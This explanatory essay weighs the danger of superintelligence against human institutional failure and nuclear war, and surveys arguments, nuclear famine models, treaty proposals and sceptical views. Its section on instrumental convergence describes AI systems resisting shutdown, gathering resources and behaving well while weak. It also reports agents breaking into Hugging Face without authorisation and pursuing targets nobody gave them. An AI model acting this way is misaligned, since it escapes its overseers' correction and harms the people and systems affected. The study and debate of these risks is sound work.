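# Superintelligent AI and human institutional failure: which is the greater danger?

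## What is being compared: superintelligence, human-driven systems and nuclear war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers think AI could reach this level and would then be at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Others answer that the pressing danger is people and the systems they run, including bureaucracies that fail, states that arm themselves, companies that race each other, and publics that believe false things. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it comes from people using the same words for different things, which is easier to fix.

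### Intelligence beyond the human level

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of superintelligence its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which described a machine that would outdo even the cleverest person at every "intellectual" activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, with AI systems building better AI systems and capability rising ever faster. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who quote this passage as a warning tend to leave out Good's claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

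The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term "superintelligence" as it is now generally used. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition covers any hardware, from a single computer to cultured brain tissue, and does not require consciousness. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess.

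Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, illustrates them with examples.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It might write an operating system in one minute, which no number of human programmers could manage by working together.
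- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far outstrips anything that exists now. The nearest present-day thing is a corporation that designs every part of a smartphone at once. Bostrom keeps the term for groups far more capable than that.
- A quality superintelligence thinks thoughts that people in practice cannot. The usual comparison is with Einstein: ten thousand average physicists, set to invent general relativity from scratch, would probably fail.

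The three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. Adding minds helps when people can work on parts of a job in parallel, but helps much less when each step depends on the one before. Bostrom also argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so that in the long run they can all reach the same results.

None of this settles whether a machine has to exceed a typical person, the best expert in each field, or a large organisation with thousands of specialists and a budget. AGI is closest to the typical-person standard, although no one person can do surgery, patent law and compiler design. Bostrom and Good both compare machines with the best individuals. Neither definition mentions organisations, but many arguments about danger depend on that comparison, because a machine that tried to overpower humanity would face armies and governments with all their accumulated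 knowledge.

People switch between these thresholds in both directions. Some show that a system outperforms the best mathematicians and conclude that it could outwit a state. Others observe that humanity as a whole is already far more capable than any one person and conclude that superhuman intelligence is nothing new. The second argument conflicts with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. People dispute whether that exclusion is fair, but anyone who uses the word in Bostrom's sense has accepted it.

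### Human-driven systems

A human-driven system is one in which people make the decisions while following roles, rules and incentives. Ministries, companies, markets and armies are examples. Such systems have collective intelligence, a problem-solving ability that belongs to the group rather than to any one member, and they are better at solving some problems than others.

*Superintelligence 5* uses the American retailer Target to show how a company can plan cleverly but still depend on individuals to react. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can try to stop the thief, and will react about as fast as any person guarding their own gum. The company may have put a great deal of thought into its procedures and incentives, but it did so months or years earlier. When something happens that the procedures don't cover, the company can at first rely only on the employee.

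It is hard to say how much more capable a group becomes as it grows. In the discussion under the same guide, one commenter reports counting significant scientific advances from four lists and finding that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by perhaps as much, which would leave total output roughly flat. The commenter blames the way science is organised, saying it cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others reply that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a forum comment with unpublished data and the count fits both explanations. The example still shows why "a large organisation" is a poor unit for measuring intelligence, since one with ten times the staff may not be ten times as capable.

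Human-driven systems can also produce results that no member wants. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which introduces the institute's yearbook. Great powers protect their own security in ways that leave everyone feeling less secure, which gives each of them a reason to do more of the same, even if none of them is acting stupidly.

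The category of human-driven systems has no sharp boundary. A ministry that uses software to sort applications is still human-driven, but if its officials sign whatever the software decides, it is human-driven mostly in name.

### Global and existential catastrophe

"Catastrophe" can also mean two things. A global catastrophe kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity, but humanity can recover from it. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to direct its future, which could happen even if billions of people go on living. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly describes threats that could "permanently cripple or destroy humanity". RAND, an American policy research institute, lists six hazards that could set civilisation back badly, including AI and nuclear war, but holds that only some of them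 raise the prospect of extinction.

The gap between the two categories is larger than it sounds. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and notes that a few thousand could in time revive the species. Such a plague would ordinarily be called the end of the world, but under the definition it would be a global catastrophe, provided the survivors recovered.

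People who care mainly about those now living may think it pedantic to distinguish between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. For people who also count the generations that would otherwise have followed, most of the loss comes from killing the last fraction of a percent, because no one would be left to have descendants. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and still rank the dangers differently.

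### The nuclear yardstick

"As dangerous as nuclear weapons" could refer to what the weapons have done in war or to what a large war would do now. The two differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

Even the historical death toll is uncertain. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) finds that estimates for the two atomic bombings of August 1945 cluster around two totals. American officials and officers in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, or 110,000 together. Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s estimated 140,000 and 70,000, or 210,000 together, after adding groups that the first count had missed, such as Korean forced labourers and commuters. Nearly all the estimates include only deaths in the first few months after the bombings. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to average the two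 totals and advises people to say whose number they are using.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI puts the world total in January 2026 at 12,187 warheads, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Russia and the United States hold around 83 percent of the usable stockpile. The world total has fallen in most years since the cold war because the two countries dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising.

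In 2022, a group of climate, crop and fishery scientists modeled the effects of nuclear wars of several sizes. In their scenarios, bombs dropped on cities start firestorms that send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. Farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest war and 14.8 °C in the largest, and harvests fail far from any explosion. In the largest war, calories from the main crops fall by about 90 percent three to four years after the war.

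The first five rows of the results table cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last row covers a war with strikes on the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Warheads used | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
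| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, hunger accounts for far more people than the bombs do. The last two columns overlap because the modellers did not subtract the direct deaths before dividing up the food, so adding the columns would count some people twice. The final figure is about 80 percent of the baseline population, the 6.7 billion people living in the modelled countries in 2010.

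The figures in the famine column depend heavily on what people do after the war. The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food, that stores run out in the first year and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. Under the most favourable assumptions, with all feed crops going to people, no household waste and food shared equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even in the 500-warhead war. Whether 2.5 billion people or none go without food therefore depends on what governments, traders and households do, so part of the nuclear toll reflects how human-driven systems respond as well as the effects of the bombs. The modellers also left out some factors that would lower the toll, such as hardier crops and unconventional foods, and others that would raise it, such as fuel and fertiliser shortages.

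The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a later and more cautious assessment ordered by the US Congress, gives no death toll. The committee ran no models of its own. It traced the steps from detonation to social collapse or recovery and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at each one, with the behaviour of fires and people among the least understood parts. It proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible large war, less than half the 4,400 in the table's last row, and judged that a state would more likely use around half its arsenal than all of it. The 4,400 figure is more than every warhead now deployed but only about 45 percent of the usable stockpile, so whether it is too high depends on which of these counts as the arsenal.

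Scientists disagree mainly about how much sooty smoke from a nuclear war would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports wide agreement that a large mass of smoke there would cool the planet. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, tend to find less. Ross suspects that institutional interest influences the laboratories' findings but grants that the uncertainties are real, and such an interest would not settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, its brief includes radiological effects, which the National Academies' review excluded.

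The models' figure of five billion depends on cities burning, the soot rising and trade stopping. Even then, more than a billion people would still have food, and Australia and New Zealand would be among the least affected countries. The Scientific American article considers a more extreme case, the launch of all 12,000-plus warheads. Vermeer's team at RAND judged that even this would most likely not cause extinction, because the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. On present evidence, nuclear war is the prime example of a global catastrophe, but calling it existential requires the further claim that the survivors would never recover.

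### The 2023 statement and four views of the comparison

The best-known pairing of AI with nuclear war is in the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than a hundred professors of AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some people from outside the field also signed, such as the astronomer Martin Rees and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane.

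The sentence ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority but gives no probability or death toll. It also places extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, which most models suggest some people would survive. Critics immediately objected that company leaders were still funding the technology they were warning about, and might be issuing the warning for publicity or to shape regulation in their favour. They also argued that known harms deserved more attention. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

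Not everyone accepts that reply, and people have since taken roughly four views. The first is that a superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because it could pursue its own aims with abilities nobody could match. The second is that human failures are the more pressing threat, because they are already killing people and human institutions already have the weapons. Both views treat AI and institutional failure as separate dangers to be compared. The other two views reject that separation. The third is that companies, states and markets are themselves superhuman agents with goals no person chose, so what people fear from AI has existed for centuries. The fourth is that institutional failure is how people would come to build dangerous AI and trust it with power, so the two dangers are a single process.

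## The case that superintelligence would be as dangerous as nuclear weapons

Several well-known researchers think a superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Bostrom made the case in a 2014 book, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, made another version of it in *Human Compatible* in 2019. Hinton and Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, have warned of catastrophe for several years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, are the most pessimistic, and called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These researchers disagree about the odds and about what governments should do, but they rely on similar reasoning.

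### The argument in six premises

1. People can build machines far more intelligent than themselves. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives physical reasons to expect no ceiling at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer who wants ten times the computing power can often just connect ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal held back the growth of the human brain.
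2. Companies are trying to build such machines, and none has much reason to stop alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a collective action problem in which even executives who fear the technology keep building it. Elon Musk, for one, has indicated that the race would go on without him.
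3. Nobody can reliably set the machines' goals. Developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights, or trillions, until the system performs well in training. Nobody can then edit the weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training.
4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
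5. When two agents want incompatible things, the more capable one prevails. Hinton often remarks that people know of hardly any case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, apart from a baby and its mother. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.
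6. The first failure may be final. With superhuman intelligence, wrote Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time* magazine, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

If all six premises hold, building a superintelligence by present methods would probably cause humanity to lose control over its future, and perhaps to go extinct, whoever built it. This could happen even if the machine were neither malicious nor conscious. Scher and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. A system might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or people might die as a side effect of its actions because its goals didn't include their survival.

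People who hold this view differ most on the premise about goals. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Russell and Bengio, at least, think the problem can be solved. Russell blames the habit of giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it optimise, and thinks that a machine uncertain about what people want would have reason to defer to them. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop AI that is trustworthy by design. According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026.

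The argument depends heavily on its last premise, that people might not be able to recover from the first failure. Without it, the argument predicts accidents, some of them terrible, followed by repairs, which is how aviation became safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that current models already offer a wealth of insight into what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. The central question is whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and nobody can test this directly on a superintelligence until one exists.

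### Instrumental convergence

Russell illustrates the thesis with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch the coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody has told it to value its own survival.

This reasoning applies beyond the coffee example. Let p be the probability that a system reaches its goal if it keeps running, and q the probability if people shut it down. For most goals p is larger than q, because few others are working towards exactly the same thing. Resisting shutdown is then the better plan whenever the attempt itself lowers the chance of success by less than p − q. Getting money, computing power or spare copies of itself also helps the system, since these raise p for nearly any goal. Bostrom lists five such intermediate aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking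 better, inventing better technology and acquiring resources. A system has reason to keep its present goals because a later version with different goals would stop working towards them.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger lies more in plans themselves than in anything peculiar to the mind that makes them. A plan good enough to achieve something extremely difficult will tend to involve acquiring resources and removing obstacles, which can include people.

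The thesis applies mainly to systems that pursue aims over time, and hardly at all to one that answers a question and stops. "Most goals" also refers to all conceivable goals, whereas developers train for particular ones and might manage to train in a willingness to be switched off. Bostrom argues that giving machines modest goals would not necessarily remove the danger. In his example, a machine ordered to make exactly one million paperclips makes them but can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps acquiring the means to check.

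A weak system that resisted shutdown would probably fail, and its makers would retrain it, so by the same reasoning it has cause to cooperate for now. A weak system would therefore be likely to behave well whether or not its goals are the intended ones. This makes the danger harder to rule out by observation, but it also makes the thesis harder to refute, which critics may fairly hold against it.

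### Three meanings of the nuclear comparison

"As dangerous as nuclear weapons" can be a claim about severity, priority or remedies. People conflate the three, although evidence for one may not support the others.

MIRI claims that a superintelligence would be more destructive than nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence built by current methods to leave none. Scher and colleagues also count wars, engineered pathogens and AI-assisted tyranny among the risks of advanced AI, but think humanity would probably survive those. They consider only the loss of control to a superintelligence irreversible.

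The 2023 Statement on AI Risk is about how much priority AI risk should get. A danger can deserve as much attention as nuclear war without being as deadly, if it is more likely or if governments have done less about it. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument from a hypothetical ten percent chance of extinction. They point out that regulators in industries such as nuclear power demand strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

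In September 2026, Bengio told the news agency AFP that controlling AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and that it calls for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. Bengio also mentioned the destruction of humanity in the interview but called it "an extreme", adding that even a shutdown of the banking system would be very serious. Digi.no's Norwegian news report on the remarks is headlined *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* ("AI is like nuclear weapons", 2026), but in the text Bengio likens the two only as problems of international control.

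### Where bombs and machines differ

Yudkowsky wrote the best-known list of differences between AGI and nuclear weapons in 2023. Its original heading referred to ten "obvious reasons" why AGI is the more serious danger, but the list has seventeen. Mowshowitz (2023) quoted it in full and corrected the number in *AI 6 agents of change*, an issue of a weekly newsletter.

Anyone who holds a trained AI system can copy it like any other file. Yudkowsky contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where making one does not let its makers deploy 100,000 more straight afterwards. AI systems also already help to build their successors, which warheads cannot do. Copies of an AI system need chips to run on, though, and somebody has to buy those chips or hack into computers that have them. Hardware therefore limits how fast a system could multiply, but this limit rises as the world builds more data centres.

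AI is harder to detect than nuclear weapons in some ways, but not in all. Yudkowsky notes that the materials and factories for nuclear weapons are relatively easy to spot. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Yet Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, base their proposed treaty on the observation that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. These claims are compatible because inspectors can find a large data centre but cannot tell from outside what it is computing, and a finished model fits on a few storage drives.

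Yudkowsky argues convincingly that scientists understand nuclear weapons better than they understand superintelligence. The best example is the Manhattan Project physicists' worry that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did a calculation they knew how to do and found several independent reasons why it could not happen. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence. Weapon designers have made mistakes too. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. But Yudkowsky goes too far in writing that nuclear weapons make huge poisonous explosions "and that's it". Most of the harm in a large nuclear war would probably come later, through famine, and scientists understand such a war much less well than the weapons themselves.

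States own nuclear weapons, while private companies are building frontier AI. In one respect this makes AI easier to control, because a government can license, inspect or close a company under its own laws but can't do any of that to a foreign army. But the money in AI makes it harder to control. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, observe that investors are not pouring tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, or paying supervirus engineers millions a year. They ask readers to imagine nuclear power stations that became more profitable the more highly their owners enriched the uranium, until at some unknown level of enrichment the fuel ignited the atmosphere, with half a dozen companies enriching as fast as they can. Unlike the comparison with weapons, this analogy captures the fact that the product is also the hazard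 and that every step before the last one is profitable. It also depends on the threshold existing, which the six premises are meant to show.

According to Yudkowsky, it would be hard for a full nuclear exchange to happen by accident, without any human deciding on it. An AI system might do great harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. But the difference is one of degree. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and fear that states losing an AI race would be tempted to hand that decision to AI. Nuclear war would then be one way AI kills people, and adding the two risks together would count some deaths twice.

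About five of the seventeen points concern people more than technology. Yudkowsky argues that politicians take nuclear weapons seriously, that countries have sensible plans for them, and that eminent physicists don't mock the idea that an arsenal might be dangerous. These points describe attitudes in 2023 and could become false even if the technology stayed the same. Some already look dated, since heads of government now discuss AI risk with each other.

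The closest similarity between superintelligence and nuclear weapons is in how rival states behave. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China to reach AGI. Two, being overtaken by the rival and stumbling into a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that both sides lose control of what they have built. A nuclear arms race gives each government a weapon it can control, but those who argue that superintelligence is dangerous predict that even the winner of an AI race would not control its system.

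### The nuclear winter objection

Some nuclear specialists object that the comparison picks the wrong nuclear danger. *Today's AI Threat*, an article promoted by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, criticises the 2023 statement for inviting people to think of AI as like the sudden, extreme effects of launching nuclear weapons. That picture dates from the early cold war, and researchers have since learned to worry about slower effects on climate and food. The article argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, with uncertain effects that cascade through global systems and have already begun in disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

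The best reply is that the article is about present AI, as its title shows, while the argument for danger is about systems that do not yet exist. Moreover, nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions, so someone who fully accepts the analogy could conclude that AI is worse than the signatories implied.

The objection is stronger against remedies borrowed from nuclear policy. A ban on the largest training runs would do nothing about fake videos or recommendation algorithms, because systems already in use produce those harms. "Today's AI" has also changed since the article came out. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a takeover would be as sudden as an attack but would also cascade through global systems, so it fits neither picture neatly.

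### Remedies on the nuclear model: a treaty and a threat

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would control AI chips much as arms control agreements control enriched uranium. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. Developers already commonly exceed the upper limit, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that amount to train.

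To check compliance, member states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more chips, the treaty would also ban some research, with interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban. The United States and China would lead the governing council and follow the same rules as everyone else. In that respect the treaty is stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons.

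Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and enforcement could serve authoritarian ends. They also admit that the political will does not exist. They oppose half measures because, they argue, a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by just the United States and China might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

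Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs. He later explained that he meant destroying a rogue data centre by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons, and not a nuclear first strike. This position makes sense only if a superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war, so it depends more than any other proposal on the claim that superintelligence is at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

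*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, modelled on the cold war's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Expecting this, no state would make the bid. The three think governments are already more or less in this position, and want them to make it stable by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate and building data centres away from cities. They also want controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

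The strategy resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation if a state uses weapons it already has. Here the threat has to stop a rival before it finishes building superintelligence, so the attacker has to know how close the rival is, which makes the problem of counting more serious. Rendall and colleagues warn that states will reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis. A treaty needs the same information but gets it through inspections, which take longer to arrange but are less likely to start a war. There may be time to arrange them, since Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

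### The warnings of September to November 2026

Most of the warnings in autumn 2026 came from people who build AI. On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes his accusation that the two companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten, but said the company was trying its best.

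Three days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than a thousand AI workers had petitioned the American government. Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, pursuing targets nobody had given them. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, modelled on the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and their governments would finally seek terms with authoritarian ones.

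Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He proposed laws that would include limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which has a cold-war precedent. Bengio repeated the warning to an American audience the same month, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

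The official American response was much milder than the nuclear model. President Trump dismissed the warnings as hoaxes on 14 September. Two weeks later, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

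Others questioned the motives of those giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that a slowdown would let the American front-runners stay ahead. A commercial motive justifies distrusting a company's choice of rules, but it is a poor reason to reject the six premises, which are also defended by Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who don't run any of these companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the claims themselves as baseless and accuses the companies of using talk of catastrophe to distract from the harm they are already doing.

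## The case that human failures are the more pressing threat

Bender argues that the claims about superintelligence are baseless and that they distract people from present harm. Neither argument depends on the other. Someone who expects superintelligence next year could still think that executives talk about it to avoid awkward questions. The wider view that people and their institutions are the danger to worry about also combines separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Its defenders claim that superintelligence is unlikely or far off, that people are already doing serious harm, or that people will do the worst damage before any machine could.

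### "We have no idea how to create such machines"

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes the claim about likelihood most bluntly. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a warmed-over version of an idea from the 1960s, meaning Good's intelligence explosion.

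If Newport is right, the argument for danger fails at its first premise. But not knowing how to design something is a weaker barrier when an automated training process does most of the designing. There is also now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio is sceptical, and points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Those are good reasons to want the redacted evidence, but they don't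 show that progress stayed at its old pace. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of speed is far short of an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each belief in the superintelligence camp combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. This allows a more careful scepticism, which accepts the direction but disputes the speed.

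Proving that superintelligence is impossible would rule it out as a danger, but it would not make other dangers any worse. Most of the case that human failures are the more pressing threat would still need to be made.

### Harm that is already happening

Natasha Lennard (2026), a columnist for The Intercept, bases her case on existing harms rather than forecasts. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, she points to data centres, "AI war machines" and technology controlled by billionaires such as Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir. Matt Stoller (2026), who writes about monopolies, is more concerned with political power. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, he sees the more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how governments regulate it.

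The claim that human failures already cause harm is the hardest to deny, but people often conclude too much from it. An existing harm may still be much smaller than one that is only possible. Most householders are sure to have a heating bill and will never have a fire, but they still buy fire insurance.

### People will get there first

In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the British journalist Jonathan Cook (2026) accepts that a self-improving system, if anyone can engineer one, would have goals people cannot fathom and would probably care no more about people than people care about ants or spiders. He nevertheless blames the super-rich, who he says have already wrecked much of the planet in pursuit of power and profit and now have a new tool for destroying the rest. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also locates the danger in human behaviour. She argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that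 AI threatens humanity from within, as people give up confidence in their own judgement, and that this can happen even if the machines are not intelligent.

Cook's claim is about which catastrophe comes first, so it depends on when each would happen. Suppose people have a chance h each year of causing a global catastrophe by themselves, and superintelligence is T years away. The chance that people cause a catastrophe before superintelligence arrives is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If h is 1 percent, that comes to about 10 percent when T is ten years, 40 percent when T is fifty and 63 percent when T is a hundred. If T is ten years, h would have to be almost 7 percent for the human catastrophe to be more likely than not to come first. These figures are invented, but they show that the claim depends heavily on superintelligence being far off. Cook could reply that the human catastrophe has already begun,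 in which case the dispute is about how bad it will get.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

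The prediction depends on how long a new capability takes to affect society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk divide this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn what the products are good for, for example by making simple apps. Then organisations, laws and working habits adapt, which is slow because many people often have to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

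They restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), partly to correct readers who took them for AI sceptics. They argue that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, companies and regulators have many opportunities to intervene and can worry less about the pace of laboratory progress. Their evidence for slow uptake includes OpenAI's "thinking" models, which fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used on a given day almost a year after release. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 percent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

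Those numbers are old by the standards of the field, and a later development complicates one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a suitable model automatically. A company can apparently remove some barriers to adoption with one product change. Others are harder to remove, and their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

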